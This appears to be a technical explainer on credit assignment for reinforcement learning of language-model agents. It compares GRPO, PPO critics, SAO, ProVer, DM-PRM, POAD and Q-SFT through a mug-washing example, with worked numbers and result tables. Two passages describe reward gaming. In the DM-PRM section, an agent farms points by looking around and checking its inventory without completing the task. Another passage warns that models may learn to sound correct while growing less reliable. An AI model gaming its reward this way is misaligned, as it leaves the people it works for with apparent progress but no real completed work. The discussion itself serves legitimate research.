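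Suppose the agent opens the drawer, closes it, washes the mug, walks to the desk and puts the mug down. It receives the reward of 1 at the end. If the program has no other information, it gives all five commands the same credit, so opening the drawer becomes more likely along with washing the mug. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that the opposite error occurs in failed episodes, where the program penalises useful progress too.

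These errors cancel in the long run. A command that makes no difference turns up in failures as often as in successes, so the pushes on it average out. But this can take many episodes. If an agent succeeds about half the time and a command raises that chance by 2 percentage points, the program needs about 5,000 episodes with the command and 5,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. With a few hundred episodes, luck largely determines which minor commands the training favours.

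### Other attempts or a critic as the baseline

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The program runs the agent several times from the same prompt, and episode i gets the credit

Aᵢ = (Gᵢ − mean of the group's returns) / standard deviation of the group's returns

If two of eight attempts succeed, every token the agent wrote in those two gets a credit of +1.73, and every token it wrote in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every token gets zero credit, and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. This is common early in training. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a small open model's first round, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups in ALFWorld and 14 of 16 in WebShop.

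*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) trains a critic alongside the model, usually with generalised advantage estimation. The critic's estimates can separate good steps from bad ones within an episode. Suppose the agent washes the mug and then leaves it in the drawer, so the episode fails. GRPO lowers the probability of both commands. An accurate critic estimates the chance of success at 0.305 before washing, 0.80 after it and 0 at the end. If the program credits each command with the change in the estimate, washing the mug gets +0.495 and leaving the mug in the drawer gets −0.80.

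PPO also limits how far one batch of episodes can move the model. If ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, the program maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more likely than it was. GRPO normally uses the same rule.

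PPO needs a critic, which is often a second copy of the model, and the critic harms training when its estimates are wrong. Many developers therefore switched to GRPO, which has no critic.

### The critic in GLM-5.2

Researchers returned to using a critic for long agent tasks, partly because GRPO cannot train on a group of attempts until the slowest one has finished. One attempt at repairing a program may take many times longer than another. The model changes during the wait, so the finished attempts come from an outdated version.

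In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) run each task once and train on the episode as soon as it ends. Their method, SAO, has no group of episodes to supply a baseline, so it relies on a critic. They train the critic before the main run, update it twice for each update of the model, and keep its attention layers fixed. They also exclude from training any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it.

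The researchers compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and gave GRPO the same protection against outdated tokens as SAO. The first three tests in the table are mathematics problems, and the model could run Python code to solve them. In SWE-bench Verified, the model repairs real software projects.

| Test | Before training on reward | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
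| AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 27.0% | 29.8% |

SAO's lead over GRPO is 3 to 4 points. Ordinary GRPO, without the protection, reached only 84.2% on AIME before its training collapsed, so on that test the protection mattered more than the critic. Some of SAO's lead may come from more varied data, since a batch of 128 episodes covered 128 prompts under SAO and 16 under GRPO. But a version of SAO that replaced the critic with an average of each prompt's recent rewards scored only 55.3% on BeyondAIME, so variety alone does not explain the lead.

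The gain over GRPO disappears if the critic is trained too little. When Hou and colleagues updated the critic once per round instead of twice, the BeyondAIME score fell to 69.8%, slightly below GRPO's. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up, places the problem at the start of training, when a critic without enough preparation is uncalibrated and its errors affect every advantage estimate.

Hou and colleagues, two of whom did the work as interns at the Chinese AI company Z.ai, say that SAO was part of the training of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The company's announcement, *GLM-5.2*, describes it as a model for long coding tasks with up to a million tokens of context. The model has 750 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token.

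*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also trains with a critic, and is designed for agents whose history outgrows the prompt. Such an agent summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Writing the summary is an action whose value appears only later. When the same model did the code repairs but a different model wrote the summaries, success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.0% to 55.5%. Two attempts that continue from different summaries are not in comparable states, so the group average is a poor baseline for either, whereas a critic can read each summary and estimate its value. Training on both the repairs and the summaries raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 of these tasks.

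These results are good evidence that a large developer found a critic worth the resources it requires. They do not show how much the critic contributed to GLM-5.2, since the published comparisons use smaller models. Other tests have favoured methods without a critic. In Fan and colleagues' table of ALFWorld results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO completes 54.4% of tasks and GRPO 66.3%, although the PPO figure comes from an earlier paper. How well developers train a critic may matter more than whether they use one.

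### Testing suspected turning points

Jung and colleagues avoid a permanent critic by measuring the advantage with fresh rollouts, but only at points where the extra rollouts seem worthwhile. Their method, ProVer, starts from a GRPO group of eight attempts. If some but fewer than half succeed, ProVer shows GPT-5.4-mini one successful attempt and short previews of the failures. This judge can search the failed attempts and read parts of them. It then picks the stretch of up to four turns that seems to have made the difference between success and failure.

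The program restores the environment to the moment just before that stretch and lets the current agent finish the task eight times. It does the same from the moment just after the stretch. The advantage of the stretch is

success rate from after the stretch − success rate from before it

If the result is positive, the program adds it to the GRPO credit of every token in the stretch. The program therefore uses the judge's opinion to choose where to measure and the environment to determine how much credit to give.

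For example, if two of eight attempts at the mug task succeed, every command in a successful attempt starts with a credit of 0.75 (this version of GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation). If the judge picks "clean mug", and fresh rollouts succeed 30% of the time before that command and 80% after it, the command's credit rises by 0.5 to 1.25. A useless command to look in the drawer keeps its credit of 0.75, because ProVer only changes the credit of the stretch that the judge picks.

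Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 30% both before and after a stretch, the estimated change is still positive 39% of the time. Because the program discards negative estimates, these errors do not cancel, and a useless stretch receives an average bonus of about 0.09. The overall effect is small if the judge mostly proposes useful stretches.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. SearchQA is a set of questions that the agent answers by searching a collection of documents.

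| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| Credit directly from a model's judgement (CriticSearch) | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| ProVer, random stretches | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| ProVer, GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| ProVer, GPT-5.4 as judge | 96.3% | 47.2% | 43.8% |

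Extra rollouts did not help when the program used them for additional complete attempts, and gave no consistent gain when it used them on random stretches (second and fourth rows). On SearchQA, 62.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's proposals had a positive estimate, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. The 2-billion-parameter version of the model averaged 54.1% over the three tests with GRPO and 59.4% with ProVer.

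Jung and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each trained model, which does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The worse scores with the stronger judge may therefore be due to chance. With ProVer, the 4-billion-parameter agent generated 2% to 17% more text during training. ProVer needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and it cannot help until at least one attempt succeeds.

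### Asking whether a step made progress

*The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) defines a *decision model* as a model that takes a description of a situation, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Fan and colleagues used one, Jev 1.13, to score every step of every training episode. They asked it whether each step made progress towards completing the task, given the task and everything earlier in the log. The log includes the environment's replies and records whether the episode succeeded.

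Their method, DM-PRM, turns the probability of "yes", written q, into a credit:

credit = (q − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of q over all the steps in the group of attempts. The program multiplies the credit by a weight and adds it to the advantage from the existing training method. Credit differs between steps even when every attempt fails, so the model can learn from groups that give GRPO no training signal. In one such group, opening the fridge and taking a potato scored high, and actions that had no effect scored near zero.

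The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after adding DM-PRM. GiGPO and GraphGPO already assign some credit to individual steps by comparing episodes that pass through the same state.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
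| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gain over GRPO in ALFWorld was large and appeared in all three training runs. Scoring the steps cost less than $20 per run. Agents trained with these scores went on to places they had not searched, while agents trained with GRPO or GiGPO more often returned to places they had already visited.

A simple rule could not replace the decision model. Fan and colleagues tried a rule that gave a step 1 point unless it was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier step with the same result. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which earned points without helping it complete the task. After 60 rounds, the agent succeeded in 11% of familiar rooms with this rule, compared with 37% with plain GRPO and 72% with DM-PRM.

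The credit compares each step's score with that of the average step, which caused a separate problem in WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases score low on average. Suppose that a right purchase scores 0.90, a wrong one 0.10 and the average step 0.50, and that nine purchases in ten are wrong. Purchases then average 0.18, and training on this credit makes the agent buy less. Fan and colleagues therefore compare each WebShop step only with steps of the same kind. A right purchase is now 0.72 above its baseline and a wrong one 0.08 below. Because wrong purchases are nine times as common, these differences cancel, and the credit has no net effect on how often the agent buys. Someone has to choose the comparison for each environment, though the scores from the first round give a good indication of which one to use.

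DM-PRM's judgements of progress are not action values. It credits each action only for its own step, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge can change the policy that training settles on. If the decision model judged carrying a dirty mug to the desk to be progress, it would keep rewarding the mistake, and only the outcome term would counteract it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that when a step-by-step reward favours plausible steps over valid ones, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Jev has some protection against this because its input includes how each episode ended. The tests cover two simulated environments and one small model, so they provide little evidence about tasks that the decision model itself judges poorly.

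### Splitting credit between the tokens of a command

A command is usually several tokens long, and some tokens contribute more to the outcome than others. GLAM and TWOSOME, the methods that trained models to choose from a list, treated each command as a unit. POAD (policy optimization with action decomposition), a variant of PPO from 2024, instead estimates a value after every token.

Suppose the model at the sink starts its command with "go" 60% of the time and "clean" 40% of the time. The expected return after "go" is 0.10. After "clean", the model writes "mug" or "plate" with equal probability, and the resulting commands have action values of 0.80 and 0.05. The expected return is therefore 0.425 after "clean" and 0.23 before the first word.

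| Command | Credit for "clean" | Credit for second word | Advantage of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean mug | +0.195 | +0.375 | +0.57 |
| clean plate | +0.195 | −0.375 | −0.18 |

The credits for the two words in "clean plate" add up to the advantage of the whole command. If "clean" was a good start but "plate" was the wrong object, token-level credit makes only "plate" less likely, while whole-command credit makes both words less likely.

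Counting every token as an ordinary time step would introduce a new bias toward short commands. With a discount of 0.95 per token, a two-token command would lose 10% of the later reward and a nine-token command 37%. POAD applies the discount only between commands, so a long phrasing of an action has the same value as a short one.

SAO also estimates a value for each token. Its critic skips the environment's replies because the model did not write them, and links the last token of one action to the first token of the next. After 400 training steps, this version scored 66.8% on BeyondAIME. Two versions that gave all the tokens in a turn the same credit scored 60.5% and 62.8%. A turn in these tests may include long reasoning, so the benefit could be much smaller for commands of two or three words.

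### Q-SFT: probabilities trained as action values

Policy gradients raise or lower an action's probability, while the action's value is estimated separately. In Q-SFT, Hong and colleagues instead train the probabilities to represent the values. The method learns from recorded episodes, treats each token as an action, and assumes that the return lies between 0 and 1.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p(a | s) for each recorded token a. Q-SFT gives that token a weight w and spreads the rest over the other N − 1 tokens in the vocabulary:

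loss = −w log p(a | s) − Σ [(1 − w)/(N − 1)] log p(a′ | s), over all tokens a′ other than a

With w = 1 this is ordinary fine-tuning. With w = 0, as when the recorded token leads to certain failure, training moves the probability to every token except that one. The weight is a Q-learning target:

w = r + γ max p(a′ | s′) / b(a′ | s′), with the maximum over the tokens a′ in the next state s′

Here b is a second copy of the model that learns by ordinary fine-tuning to imitate the recordings.

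The division by b makes sense once we find where the loss is lowest. Suppose the three commands at the sink start with words from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the targets have settled at the action values from the original example.

| First word | Share of recordings (b) | Action value (Q) | Trained probability (p) | p / b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| clean | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
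| open | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The trained probability is almost exactly b × Q, so dividing it by b recovers the action value. The remaining 0.695 is spread thinly across the whole vocabulary. Hong and colleagues prove that p lies between b × Q* and Q* for every token whose optimal value is at least 1/(N − 1). This makes p a conservative (low) estimate of Q*, and it is lowest for tokens that are rare in the recordings.

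When the agent acts, the program combines the two copies:

π(a | s) ∝ b(a | s) × exp(β p(a | s))

This resembles the reweighting rule, with β in place of 1/α and the imitating copy as the prior. But the exponent contains p, which already includes a factor of b, so the prior counts twice. At the sink, "clean" becomes more likely than "go" only when β exceeds about 3.9. With the true action values in the exponent, a β of 1 would be enough. If 85% of the recorded actions there were "go" and 5% were "clean", the trained probabilities would be 0.085 and 0.04, and no positive β could make "clean" more likely than "go". Q-SFT can therefore correct a moderate disagreement between frequency and value but may preserve an extreme one. Using p/b in the exponent would remove this bias but would mean trusting the least reliable estimates.

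### Is Q-learning practical over a whole vocabulary?

Yan and colleagues had their critic compare a few commands partly because a model has tens of thousands of choices for each token. The usual objections to token-level Q-learning are that it must find a maximum over all these choices, that the recordings don't cover most of them, and that a language model has no output for values. Developers typically add a new output layer with random weights, which discards the information already in the model's probabilities.

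Q-SFT addresses the last objection by starting from the pretrained probabilities. The maximum is also easy to compute, since the model produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. Unrecorded tokens remain a problem. In the example above, the leftover weight gives each of them a probability of about 0.000014. If the imitating copy gives one of them 0.000001, the ratio p/b is 14, although no return can exceed 1. Taking the maximum without excluding such tokens will train the model on impossible values.

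The experiments show that the method can work at a modest scale. The language tasks used GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, and ALFWorld used LLaVA-1.6, an open model that accepts images as well as text.

| Task | Imitation of recordings | Q-learning or critic with new output layer | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, average return | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| WebShop, average score | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
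| ALFWorld, mean success over six task types | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

Q-SFT beat the other value method on all three tasks. In Twenty Questions, where Hong and colleagues also trained on a tenth of the data, its lead grew with larger versions of GPT-2, as expected if Q-SFT preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. Its ALFWorld score is still low. GPT-3.5, which produced the recordings, succeeded in 34% of them, more often than any of the trained agents, although the mix of tasks may have differed. The objection is too strong in principle, but these results do not show that token-level Q-learning is competitive for today's large models.

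### Learning from recorded outcomes

Q-SFT learns from recorded episodes and needs no new ones, which matters when a trial is slow or dangerous. The simplest way to use recordings is to imitate only the successful ones, but that discards good steps in failed episodes. A method that learns values can combine part of one episode with part of another. Suppose one recording shows an agent washing a mug and then dropping it, and another shows an agent carrying a clean mug to the desk. An agent using the learned values can wash the mug and then carry it to the desk, a sequence that neither recording contains. Hong and colleagues cite earlier proof that asking a model for a high return cannot, in general, combine episodes this way.

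If the program knows how likely each recorded action was, it can also estimate the return of a policy that nobody has tried. It multiplies each recorded return by the new policy's probability for the action and divides by the old one. Suppose that 1,000 recordings at the sink include 300 of "clean mug", of which 240 succeed, and 600 of "go to desk", of which 60 succeed. A new policy would wash the mug 90% of the time and go to the desk 10% of the time. Its estimated success rate is

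(240 × 0.9/0.3 + 60 × 0.1/0.6) / 1,000 = 0.73

The estimate gets worse as the policies diverge. If the old policy had washed the mug in 1% of cases, each of those episodes would count 90 times. If it had never washed the mug, the recordings would contain no evidence about washing it. Similarly, a shop's records of its recommendations contain no evidence about products it never showed.

A more serious error arises when the recordings omit something that influenced the choice. Suppose half the mugs are greasy, which the person at the sink can see but the recording does not mention. Washing a greasy mug raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%, and washing a clean one raises it from 90% to 95%. People wash 90% of the greasy mugs and 10% of the clean ones. In the recordings, 63.5% of the episodes with washing succeed and 82% of those without it, so a model that learns from them will estimate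 that washing lowers the chance of success. Yet an agent that always washed would succeed 77.5% of the time, and one that never washed would succeed 50% of the time. More recordings would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. An agent that tries both commands itself, without seeing the grease, avoids this error because its choice cannot depend on the grease.

### What the KL penalty keeps

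Training on reward often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, to keep the text fluent and stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. For a single choice, the reweighting rule gives the best policy under this penalty, so that policy still depends on the original likelihoods. Training reduces the disagreement between likelihood and value, but the penalty prevents it from disappearing. But a developer who has both the original and trained models can recover the relative values of the actions from the ratio between the two models' probabilities, as with DPO.

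Some recent training omits the penalty. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open 35-billion-parameter agent model whose training follows SAO, sets the penalty's weight to zero. The objective then does nothing to preserve the original ranking, and the optimal policy always takes the best action. A model trained this way can choose well and still be a bad critic, because its likelihoods carry very little information about the value of the other actions. Once the agent has stopped taking two poor commands, training hardly affects which of them is more likely, however much they differ in value.

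### Why unlikely actions stay unlikely

On average, one policy-gradient update changes an action's logit by

step size × π(a) × A(a)

The factor π(a) appears because the agent learns only from actions it takes. In the two-command example, with a step size of 1, the probability of "clean mug" passes one half after three average updates if it starts at 1/3, about 80 if it starts at 1%, and more than 700 if it starts at 0.1%, although the action's value is the same in each case. These updates are averages over many episodes, but in a single group of eight attempts, an action with a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of never appearing, and the update then does nothing to promote it.

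Training can also make a rare action even less likely. If the agent finds a second-best command first, each success with it makes that command more likely and leaves less probability for the others, including the best one. This may be why extra attempts hardly helped the model that Hwang and colleagues trained with GRPO. A bonus for untried actions helped the small models that Schmied and colleagues trained. DM-PRM seems to have a similar effect when it credits a useful new move, but neither method can reward a command that the model never writes.

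### Trained agents on new tasks

The new probabilities suit the environment and reward used in training. If the reward no longer depended on whether the mug was clean, further training would teach the agent to go straight to the desk.

The improvement often carries over to new situations within the same environment. Fan and colleagues' agent, trained with GRPO and DM-PRM, did at least as well in new ALFWorld rooms as in familiar ones, so it had not simply memorised where things were. However, the tasks in the new rooms were of the same six types and used the same commands. Replacing commands with synonyms can undo the training, as Carta and colleagues found with the GLAM agent.

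Larger models have shown somewhat broader transfer. Li and colleagues trained models on software development tasks and also tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Compared with the same models using summaries but without this training, the success rate rose from 13.5% to 20.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 21.3% to 26.2% for GLM-4.5-Air. Software development and command-line tasks have much in common, however, and both models still failed most of the command-line tasks.
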